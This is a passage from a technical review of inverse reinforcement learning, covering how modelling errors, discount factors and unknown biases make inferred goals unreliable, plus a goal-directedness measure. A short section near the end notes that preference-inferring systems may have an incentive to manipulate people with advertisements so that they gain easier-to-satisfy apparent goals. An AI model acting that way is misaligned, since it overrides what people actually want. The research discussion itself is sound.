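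Suppose, however, that when the agent's θ is below 0.001, it is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to land in a tiny window around the number it chose. An observer who knew this would conclude that θ is near 0, the opposite goal. The model is still almost exact if the window is narrow enough. If the window covers a trillionth of the range, the agent lands in it about 0.06% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.01.

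Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The proof starts with the record and then builds an agent whose quirk lies exactly where the observer looked. The record is also unrepresentative. If the observer saw 10,000 of this agent's choices, about six would fall inside the window and the rest would point to the true goal.

### When a small error stays small

Their second result gives a condition under which errors stay in proportion:

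expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The expectation covers all the records the agent might produce, so one unlucky record no longer determines the result. The average covers the situations the agent visits while pursuing its true goal.

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For both the true policy and the assumed one, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The fit then always gets worse as θ moves away from the curve's single peak, so a small error in the model can shift the best estimate only a little.

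A choice between two options shows how much the bound depends on the range of values θ can take. Option A has reward θ and option B has reward 0. An agent with θ = 1 and β = 1 picks A 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers that θ = 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If θ can lie only between −1 and 1, c is about 0.197 and the bound is 0.84, which is reasonably close. If θ can lie between −5 and 5, c falls to about 0.0002 and the bound exceeds 900, although the squared error cannot exceed 100. The bound is so loose over the wider range because an agent picks A almost every time whether θ is 4 or 5, so its choices reveal little about the exact value of θ.

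Hong and colleagues also show that, for false beliefs and for myopia, the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the bias. For false beliefs, the multiplier is 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and γ = 0.98, it is 75,000. The bound rules out a sudden jump in the error, but with a multiplier this large, even a small bias could still produce a large error.

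Log-concavity often seems natural. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will not make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a simple case where it fails. In a grid of nine cells, the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. If an agent goes up, θ = 2 and θ = 8 explain the move equally well, so a tiny modelling error could tip the estimate from one to the other. They warn that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

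### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

They then tested whether natural biases behave as the bound predicts. In three 8 × 4 grids, the observer estimated the reward for reaching a goal, considering 64 values between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. A nearer cell offered a reward of 1, lava cells trapped the agent with a reward of 0, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction.

Some simulated agents underestimated the risk of unintended moves and headed for the goal too often, which made the goal look more valuable than it was. Others were myopic and preferred the nearer cell, which made the goal look less valuable. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward was small when the KL divergence was small. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often each agent would visit each cell, so the results contain no sampling error.

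The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly their engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

In a test with human data, 10 people flew the lander, and a program learned to imitate their combined flights. The program tended to crash before reaching a pad off to one side, because the people had not allowed properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues treated this program as the true agent and gave the observer a series of models that mixed it with a near-optimal pilot. As the program's share of the mix rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large mistake.

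These results are encouraging, but each improvement to the models in the human test moved them directly towards the correct model. Researchers who study real people can't count on this, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it. In every test, the unknown goal was also a single number within a known range. This leaves little room for two very different goals to produce the same behaviour, a possibility that Skalse and Abate study.

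### Two standards for a correct goal

Skalse and Abate ask what an observer with unlimited data can guarantee. Even with a misspecified model, the observer finds a reward function that reproduces the agent's policy exactly. They test it against two standards:

- **Same optimal policies.** The best ways to act under the inferred reward function are also the best under the true one.
- **Same ordering of policies.** For every pair of policies, the two reward functions agree about which earns more.

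Reward functions that rank all policies the same way have the same optimal policies, but they can share optimal policies without ranking the rest the same way. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that matching the optimal policies is enough for a system that can find an optimal policy. In most complex environments a system can't, so it also needs to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

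Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an agent, which picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 reproduces these frequencies exactly with rewards of 0, −0.92 and −0.51. The observer ranks the best option correctly but reverses the other two, so a robot acting on this estimate would choose the worst option when the best was unavailable.

The table shows which errors each standard model can tolerate.

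| Observer's model | Same optimal policies | Same ordering of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No error tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Guaranteed if the agent gives optimal actions the highest probability in every situation | Guaranteed only if β alone is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Guaranteed for some errors, which have no simple description | Guaranteed only if the entropy weight α alone is wrong |

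The Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of behaviour under the weaker standard, but some agents discussed earlier fall outside that range. The simulated annotators preferred a fallacious answer three times out of four, so the wrong answer had the highest probability. The entropy-seeking agent also fails the standard. It values reaching the junction at 1.31, although the best exit there gives a reward of only 1. If it were offered a guaranteed 1.1 instead, it would still walk to the junction 55% of the time, and a Boltzmann observer would conclude that the junction was the better option.

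The stronger standard is much harder to meet, because β has to be the same everywhere. Suppose an agent passes two junctions. At each, one exit is better than the other by 1, but the agent chooses with β = 1 at the first junction and β = 2 at the second. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout infers a gap of 1 at the first junction and 2 at the second, and so wrongly concludes that the agent minds a mistake at the second junction twice as much.

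### Rewards that cancel out

All the guarantees in the table assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the transition function. If the observer is wrong about either, the usual models can guarantee neither standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using the example of a route with an optional stop.

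An agent can go straight home, which is worth 1, or stop at a café on the way. It has one of two goals. Under the first, arriving at the café is worth 0 and going home from there is worth 1. Under the second, these are worth 18 and −19. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the café route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first goal and 18 − 0.9 × 19 = 0.9 under the second. The agent therefore behaves the same way under both goals, whatever its β, so we can't tell which goal it has, however many of its choices we observe.

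This is potential shaping with a function Φ that is 20 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The shaping adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 for arriving and subtracts 20 for leaving, and the two cancel after discounting.

They cancel only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, the café route is worth 0.89 under the first goal and 1.09 under the second, so the first goal favours going straight home and the second favours the café. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 sees the same behaviour from both agents and must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for one of them when judged by the observer's discount factor. Judging it by the agent's discount factor does not avoid the problem, because other pairs of reward functions look identical at 0.89 and differ at 0.9.

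Errors about the transition function cause a similar problem. An action can have several outcomes, and the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected reward depends only on their average reward. Raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another therefore leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged if the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call such a change S′-redistribution.

Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose the first agent gets a reward of 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. The second gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moving left. Stepping right earns both agents 1 on average, so they behave identically. On a firm floor, where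 every step goes straight, the first agent would want to go right and the second left. An observer who thinks the slippery floor is firm will conclude that both agents like moving straight right.

Prior knowledge about the goal can remove the problem. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ordering. They could not check this because a slight discrepancy failed both of their standards just as a complete reversal did.

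### Measuring how wrong a goal is

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure called the STARC distance, which they had developed with colleagues. It compares two reward functions in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This removes differences that have no effect on the ordering of policies.
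2. Rescale both results to length 1, so that only the proportions between rewards count.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between them.

The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice between options A and B, this measure gives very different values from the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use.

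| Rewards for A and B under two goals | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (100, 0) | 9,801 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) | 0.0002 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row both goals favour A, so acting on either gives the same result. In the second row the goals conflict completely, and the third row compares a goal with indifference. Skalse and Abate also give 0.5 as the approximate distance between unrelated goals, but by their formula, goals at right angles to each other are about 0.71 apart.

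The STARC distance also limits how much an observer could lose by acting on the wrong goal. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that scores better on the inferred goal can lower the score on the true goal by only a small fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies' scores, but if it is large, some such switch lowers the score by a large fraction.

This is the basis of their first objection to Hong and colleagues, that the inferred goal can be reversed even when the squared distance is small. The objection is right in general but applies less to the grid tests, because fixing the nearer cell's reward at 1 gave the goal's reward a definite scale.

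Their second objection is that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate issue, but it directly affects their bound. If θ contains a separate reward for every possible step, potential shaping makes the log-probability flat in some directions. Then no c above zero exists, so there is no bound. The theorem can apply only when the observer already knows enough about the goal to rule out the changes that potential shaping makes to the reward.

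The third objection is that Hong and colleagues leave the strong log-concavity condition largely unexamined. They offer an intuition and a counterexample, and they take their experiments as evidence that many natural biases satisfy the condition. But the experiments show the trend that the bound predicts, which is weaker evidence than checking the condition directly.

### Small errors and opposite goals

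Skalse and Abate use a measure of distance between goals to examine whether an almost correct behavioural model gives an almost correct goal. Suppose that, for every reward function, the agent's policy differs from the observer's prediction by at most a small amount δ. The inferred goal is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if goals that are far apart always produce policies that differ by more than δ. They prove that, however small δ is, this condition fails for every behavioural model in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

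The second row of the table shows why. With β = 1, an agent with rewards of 0.01 and 0 picks A 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite goal picks it 49.75% of the time. A modelling error of half a percentage point is enough to make an observer mistake one agent for the other. Even with a perfect model, an observer would need to see about 160,000 choices to be reasonably sure that the first agent was not indifferent. Excluding reward functions with very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because options worth 10.01 and 10 produce the same percentages.

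The same choices could come from an agent with a gap of 1 that chooses very carelessly, with β = 0.01, so an observer can't dismiss such cases on the grounds that the agent hardly cares which option it gets.

Wrong parameters can cause equally severe errors. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the observer cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. The same limit applies if the observer's transition function is wrong, even for only one action in one state.

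The café example shows why this limit exists. If Φ is large enough, the rewards that cancel under the agent's discount factor dominate all others under a different one. Two goals that are almost opposite under the observer's discount factor can then produce the same behaviour, so any single inferred goal must be at least about half the scale away from one of them. In the worst case, a nearly correct discount factor therefore does not give a nearly correct ordering.

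### Why a wrong β can be harmless or harmful

A wrong β never changes the ordering of policies in this analysis. Under different conditions, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did serious harm.

An agent with β = 1 that values A 1 unit more than B picks A 73% of the time. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes β = 5 infers a gap of 0.2 units. Every gap the observer infers is a fifth of its true size, so the inferred ranking of the options is still correct.

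A single choice can badly mislead the same observer. Suppose the only candidates are a goal that favours A by 1 and a goal that favours B by 1, and the agent's true goal is the first. The agent still picks B 27% of the time, and the observer then becomes 99.3% sure that it wants B, when it should be only 73% sure. After ten choices, the agent has picked B more often than A only about 3% of the time, but in those cases the observer with β = 5 is more than 99.99% sure of the wrong goal.

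The guarantee also requires that the observer be free to shrink the rewards. Suppose the observer with β = 5 must choose from a fixed list that includes indifference and a gap of 1, but not 0.2, which would be the correct answer. It can then mistake a careless agent for an indifferent one, as in the first worked example. The actual 73% fits indifference better than a gap of 1, by a factor of about 1.9 per choice on average, so with more data the observer becomes certain that the agent is indifferent and never learns its goal. Ghosal and colleagues' observer also chose from a fixed list of reward functions, so part of the harm they found may have come from the list as well as from the small amount of data.

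*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar condition. In its model, a wrong inverse temperature only rescales the rewards, as long as the rescaled rewards stay within the observer's limit on their size. By the observer's standards, the agent's behaviour then falls short of the best possible by an amount that grows with the square of the mismatch. Halving a small error in the inverse temperature cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

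### From the worst case to ordinary goals

A worst-case result shows that no guarantee is possible without further assumptions. A single pair of reward functions is enough to prove this, so the result doesn't show how often inference fails. In Freedman and colleagues' test of wrong choice sets, for example, the typical error was harmless, but a few errors were very harmful.

The pairs that violate the guarantee also need more extreme rewards as the modelling error shrinks. In the café example, an observer whose discount factor is wrong by 0.01 can be misled about the better route if Φ is above 11. If it is wrong by 0.001, Φ has to be above 101, so the agent must like arriving at the café and dislike leaving it about a hundred times as much as it values going straight home. On the slippery floor, if only 1% of steps went diagonally, the second agent's reward for a diagonal step would have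 to be 199 instead of 2. Few people have goals like these. An observer who knew that no reward was much larger than the differences in value between the agent's options could rule out such pairs.

Some ordinary goals have large rewards that nearly cancel. In the gym example, exercising gives a reward of −16, then a reward of 30 one step later. An agent that discounts exponentially values this at −1 if γ = 0.5 and at 0.5 if γ = 0.55, so a modest error in γ reverses the conclusion about whether it should exercise. Errors in γ also matter more over long delays. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 for an agent with γ = 0.99 overestimates a reward three steps away by 3%, but one 100 steps away by a factor of 2.8.

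Skalse and Abate describe how to turn their analysis into a statement about likely cases. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a set of plausible ones with 95% probability, and the observer always picks from that set when a function in it fits the behaviour. If the model tolerates the error for every reward function in the set, the inferred goal is close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The set might contain only simple reward functions. It is hard to choose a set narrow enough to exclude the misleading pairs but broad enough to contain what the agent really wants. Hong and colleagues used very narrow sets in their tests and knew that the true goal was inside them.

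An observer's model can fit behaviour closely and still be wrong about how the agent chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has a maximum-entropy reward function that explains it. This holds even if the agent chose in a completely different way, and the reward function need not be the agent's own.

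Even with a correct model, the inferred goal may be unreliable in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the transition function or discount factor changes, rewards that used to cancel may no longer do so. For a related reason, Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward function itself, because a slight disagreement about rewards would lead to a large loss in some new environments.

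*Supervised Reward Inference* cites both groups as evidence that reward inference can be very sensitive to modelling errors, including in continuous-control tasks, although Hong and colleagues' own continuous-control tests were reassuring. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, so that the observer can learn how behaviour relates to reward instead of assuming it.

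## Whether biases and goals can be learned together

Most of the observers described so far knew either the agent's goal or the form of its bias, and used one to infer the other. An observer who knows neither could try to infer both from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails without further assumptions, even if the observer has unlimited data and prefers simple explanations.

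### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a behavioural model that produces a policy from any reward function. A pair (p, R) explains the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so any remaining doubt about p and R can't come from a shortage of data.

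Suppose someone takes cake whenever it is on the counter, but fruit when the cake is in a cupboard. At least five combinations of goal and bias explain this habit, and a helper would act differently depending on which one it assumed.

| Explanation | How the agent chooses | What it wants | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Takes the better option, except that it takes the worse one when cake is in sight | Fruit | Always provide fruit |
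| Full rationality | Always takes the better option | Cake when cake is in sight, otherwise fruit | Change nothing |
| Indifference | Follows this habit whatever it wants | Nothing | Anything |
| Anti-rationality | Always takes the worse option | Fruit when cake is in sight, otherwise cake | Reverse every choice |
| Temptation reversed | Takes the worse option, except that it takes the better one when cake is in sight | Cake | Always provide cake |

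Most people would favour temptation as the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call full rationality, indifference and anti-rationality degenerate explanations, because anyone can construct them mechanically from any policy. For instance, the fully rational agent's reward function gives 1 to each action the agent took and 0 to every other action.

The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward function, so it produces the same habit whether someone wants fruit, cake or anything else. Any reward function paired with this planner therefore explains the behaviour, and behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

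Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function. For example, if the helper must choose A or B for the agent, and each is worth between −1 and 1, the wrong choice can lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

The Boltzmann formula contains the same ambiguity. An agent with β = 1 that values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 73% of the time. So does an agent with β = −1 that values A at −1 and B at 0, because (−β)(−R) = βR. This second, anti-rational agent prefers B but usually picks A. The signs also cancel when planning over several steps if the anti-rational agent expects to make the worst possible choices later, because every Q-value then changes sign.

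If an observer starts out thinking the rational agent is 99 times as likely as the anti-rational one, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million choices, because both theories predict the same choices. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about any two theories with identical predictions. Someone who only wants predictions can use either theory, but a helper has to choose which goal to act on.

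Observing an agent in more environments can't show whether it is rational or anti-rational, although it can settle much of the usual ambiguity about the agent's rewards if the observer already knows that the agent is optimal. An anti-rational agent with the reverse goal makes the same choices as the rational one in every environment. Observers normally exclude the anti-rational agent by requiring β to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but not something they learned from the agent's choices.

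The two standard readings of the Boltzmann formula differ on whether an agent's apparent randomness belongs to its planner or its goal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in random-utility models the randomness comes from rewards that only the agent sees. On that reading, an agent that picks B 27% of the time prefers B on those occasions, and a helper should let it have B. On the noisy-rational reading, B is a mistake that the helper should prevent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, adds that if the model leaves out part of the agent's situation, the learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs and constraints.

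### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference would lead an observer to favour the wrong pairs of biases and goals. The observer would apply it by giving each pair a prior probability that falls with its description length, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

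Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program that describes the pair needs only one more step to describe the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. A program that describes the policy can describe the full-rationality pair by adding only a rule that rewards whatever the policy does and an instruction to pick the highest reward. But the temptation pair has to specify what tempts the agent, and when. Reversing that pair adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the agent wants fruit or cake.

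Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include many such details. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational, so a sensible pair seems to contain information that isn't in the policy. The result about reversed pairs does not depend on this conjecture.

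Description length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is a single character and all other pairs need very long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take little code. A critic could reject this restriction, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But to design a language that favours the sensible pair, someone would already have to know which pair is sensible, which is what the observer hoped to learn from simplicity.

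Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude them, but it would allow mixtures, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't establish these assumptions. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. People often agree about who is acting irrationally, so they must already share many such assumptions.

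### Learning how an agent plans

A few weak assumptions might be enough to learn an agent's biases and goals together. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn an agent's planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

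Their planner is a neural network with a structure based on the Bellman update. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, a program can calculate how a small change to the network or the rewards would alter the predicted actions. The program can therefore adjust either one, holding the other fixed, until the predictions match the agent's behaviour.

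Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans in the same way on similar tasks, and they add one of two further assumptions:

- **Some known rewards.** The observer knows the rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then infers the rewards on the other 1,000.
- **Near-optimality.** The observer knows none of the rewards. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and makes an initial estimate of the rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

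The simulated agents moved around random 14 × 14 grids that had seven squares with rewards. One agent was optimal. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. Another looked only a few steps ahead. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and the other underestimated it. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

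| Observer | All 12 agents | 6 agents without noise | 6 agents with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67 | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| Learned planner, some known rewards | 90 | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner that assumes a near-optimal agent | 72 | 96 | 48 |

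On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one. Much of the advantage came from not having to guess whether the agent was noisy. When the agent wasn't noisy, assuming it was optimal worked as well as learning its planner. Learning helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the observer with known rewards scored almost 99% and the one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent scored about 76%.

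Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores by more than learning raised them. With an optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners 87% to 89%, a loss of about 10 points. Learning had gained 7 to 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison does. The exact planner did best for all six agents without noise, including the five biased ones, but it scored only 9% when the otherwise optimal agent was noisy. Averaged over all 12 agents, it scored well below either learned planner.

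The observer with neither assumption scored lowest, earning 2.6% of the possible reward for every agent, yet it predicted each agent's moves on new maps better than any other observer. It predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the observer with the near-optimal start. Its identical scores across agents suggest that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what the agents wanted, as in the indifference explanation of the cake habit.

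All these agents were simulated, and 8,000 complete policies is far more than anyone could collect from one person. Also, an observer who identifies only the most rewarding square can score nearly as well as one who knows all the rewards.

### What each kind of extra information settles

An observer who knows an agent's rewards in some tasks can check whether the agent is pursuing them. If someone is known to want to win a game and usually makes winning moves, they are not anti-rational. If they play differently when the aim is to lose, they are not indifferent either. Reddy and colleagues' method for estimating what people believe about their controls also relies on tasks with known rewards. But the observer can't learn these rewards from behaviour alone, because that is the original problem. The observer has to make a normative assumption, such as that people who agree to play a game want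 to win it.

Assuming that a bias is the same across tasks rules out explanations that invent a new bias for each one. It does not determine the sign of the reward, because an agent could be anti-rational on every task. It is also a strong assumption. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases on different tasks, and an agent that is still learning may plan differently from one day to the next. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies learning agents and sets the observer easier targets than recovering the exact reward function, such as finding a reward function that leads to the same optimal policy.

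Knowing how an agent works can distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who calls a bet, although her opponent's confidence suggests that he has four of a kind. Two exactly opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand.

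An observer who could read her decision procedure might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. The procedure might instead estimate the chance from her opponent's behaviour and call when it is below one half. Reading the procedure settles the question only if the observer knows what each quantity stands for. A variable named "chance of winning" might measure something else, and the quantities in a human brain aren't labelled.

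A short list of candidate biases leaves out the degenerate planners. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A person has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, an observer who assumes optimal planning plus noise is very confident that finishing the task is worth less to the person than the effort it takes. When the person finishes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise and returns to roughly the original estimate. An observer whose list also includes hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the task is worth less to the person than the effort.

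The list has to include something close to the agent's real bias. Chan and colleagues' more successful observers knew that bias from the start. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the ambiguity from potential shaping remains even with the right planner.

### Watching and intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can learn about a user's bias in a simple setting. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed probability of success, and gradually learns which is best. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

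Suppose the user misperceives some results, seeing a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate μ then seems to succeed at rate uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, options that succeed 90% and 50% of the time seem to succeed 73% and 45% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user with the same starting beliefs whose options actually succeed at those lower rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell these two users apart by watching them, so the observer's belief about whether the user is biased never changes.

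In this example, the better option still looks better to the user. But the definition also covers a user who sees every result reversed, with u = 0 and v = 1. To that user, the same options seem to succeed 10% and 50% of the time, and an observer who assumes no bias will rank them in the wrong order.

An observer who can control the results of a user's choices can gather more evidence. Under confirmation bias, a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user loses confidence and switches, while a biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures identifies this bias with any required reliability, provided that the user is confident enough in the option beforehand. The observer can calculate the required length of the run from the user's initial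 beliefs.

Forced failures are similar to known rewards, because the observer knows what result the user received. They also reveal only some biases. If a user misses some successes but always recognises failures (v = 0), the test can't detect this bias, because biased and unbiased users see forced failures the same way. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

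### Why richer models can still mislead

An observer who considers many planners usually chooses between them by how well each predicts behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans show how this can favour the wrong goal. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors about how the person pursues it gets two days wrong, so it predicts only 98% correctly. An observer who keeps the better predictor infers the wrong goal, and will expect the person to continue the boring task even when a shortcut appears.

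They consider the objection that people work towards a goal in a recognisable way, so a model with the right goal should better predict the details of their behaviour. They accept that this is reasonable, but point to language modelling, where linguists expected models based on the tree structure of sentences to do well, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better.

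More varied data would expose the mistake about boring tasks, but not every mistake. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and in denial about the risks. Both accounts could correctly predict his behaviour in every situation an observer might test. Steinhardt and Evans argue that people choose between such accounts by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into formal assumptions.

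The question also arises when the observer influences the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that those people like the products. The purchases are also consistent with the advertisements having overridden what people wanted. A system that can't distinguish between these explanations may have an incentive to manipulate people, because it can give them new apparent goals that are easier to satisfy.

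One proposal is to give more weight to decisions that people have thought about at length, discussed with experts or tried out first. This assumes that careful choices are closer to what people value. The method would count against the smoker's habit if he decided to quit after careful thought, but not if he thought it over and still wanted to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning such ideas into practical and safe algorithms is an unsolved problem.

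## Tests on artificial agents whose objective is known

An observer cannot check an inferred goal against what the smoker really values, but can compare an artificial agent's inferred goal with the reward function its developer used. If a program calculates the best policy for a reward function, that function is the agent's objective by construction. A language model trained on a reward function may have learned to pursue something else, so the observer knows only its training objective.

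### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). This measures how strongly an agent's behaviour supports attributing a given goal to it, whereas IRL looks for the goal the agent is pursuing. MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when that helps us predict its behaviour.

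The observer starts with a candidate utility function U, which gives the total reward for each course of events. For every level of expected utility that some policy could earn, the observer finds the policy with the greatest entropy that earns it. Together these policies cover every level of competence. The score is how much better the best-fitting one predicts the agent than uniform random choice does:

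MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n))].

Here π is the agent's policy and π′ is one of the maximum-entropy policies. The sum runs over the agent's decisions. In each decision, the agent is in situation s and picks d from n options. For a single decision, every π′ is a Boltzmann policy, and β can take any value, including negative ones. For longer plans, π′ follows the maximum-causal-entropy model.

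Suppose an agent chooses between two options and takes the one with higher utility 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so the best fit has βΔU = ln 9, where ΔU is the gap in utility. The average log-probability of the agent's choices is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with −ln 2 = −0.693 for random choice. The score is the difference, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An agent that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always takes the better option scores 0.693. At 0.368 nats per choice, ten choices are typically about 40 times more likely under the fitted model than under random choice.

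Doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged, so the measure avoids the ambiguity between β and the size of the reward. But the highest possible score is the sum of ln n over all the decisions, so a long task can produce a much higher score than a short one.

An agent that takes the better option only 10% of the time also scores 0.368, because a negative β fits it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. But a high score alone doesn't show whether the agent seeks an outcome or avoids it. They suggest that one could separate the two by making the score negative when the agent earns less than a random one would. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure like this, which also adjusts for the agent's capabilities.

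### Results in a windy grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares between them. The goal gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give −10 and all other squares give −1. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square.

They scored each agent twice, first on the true reward function and then without telling the algorithm what the reward was. In the second case, a neural network assigns a utility to every square, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

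- It calculates the maximum-entropy policy for the current utilities and β.
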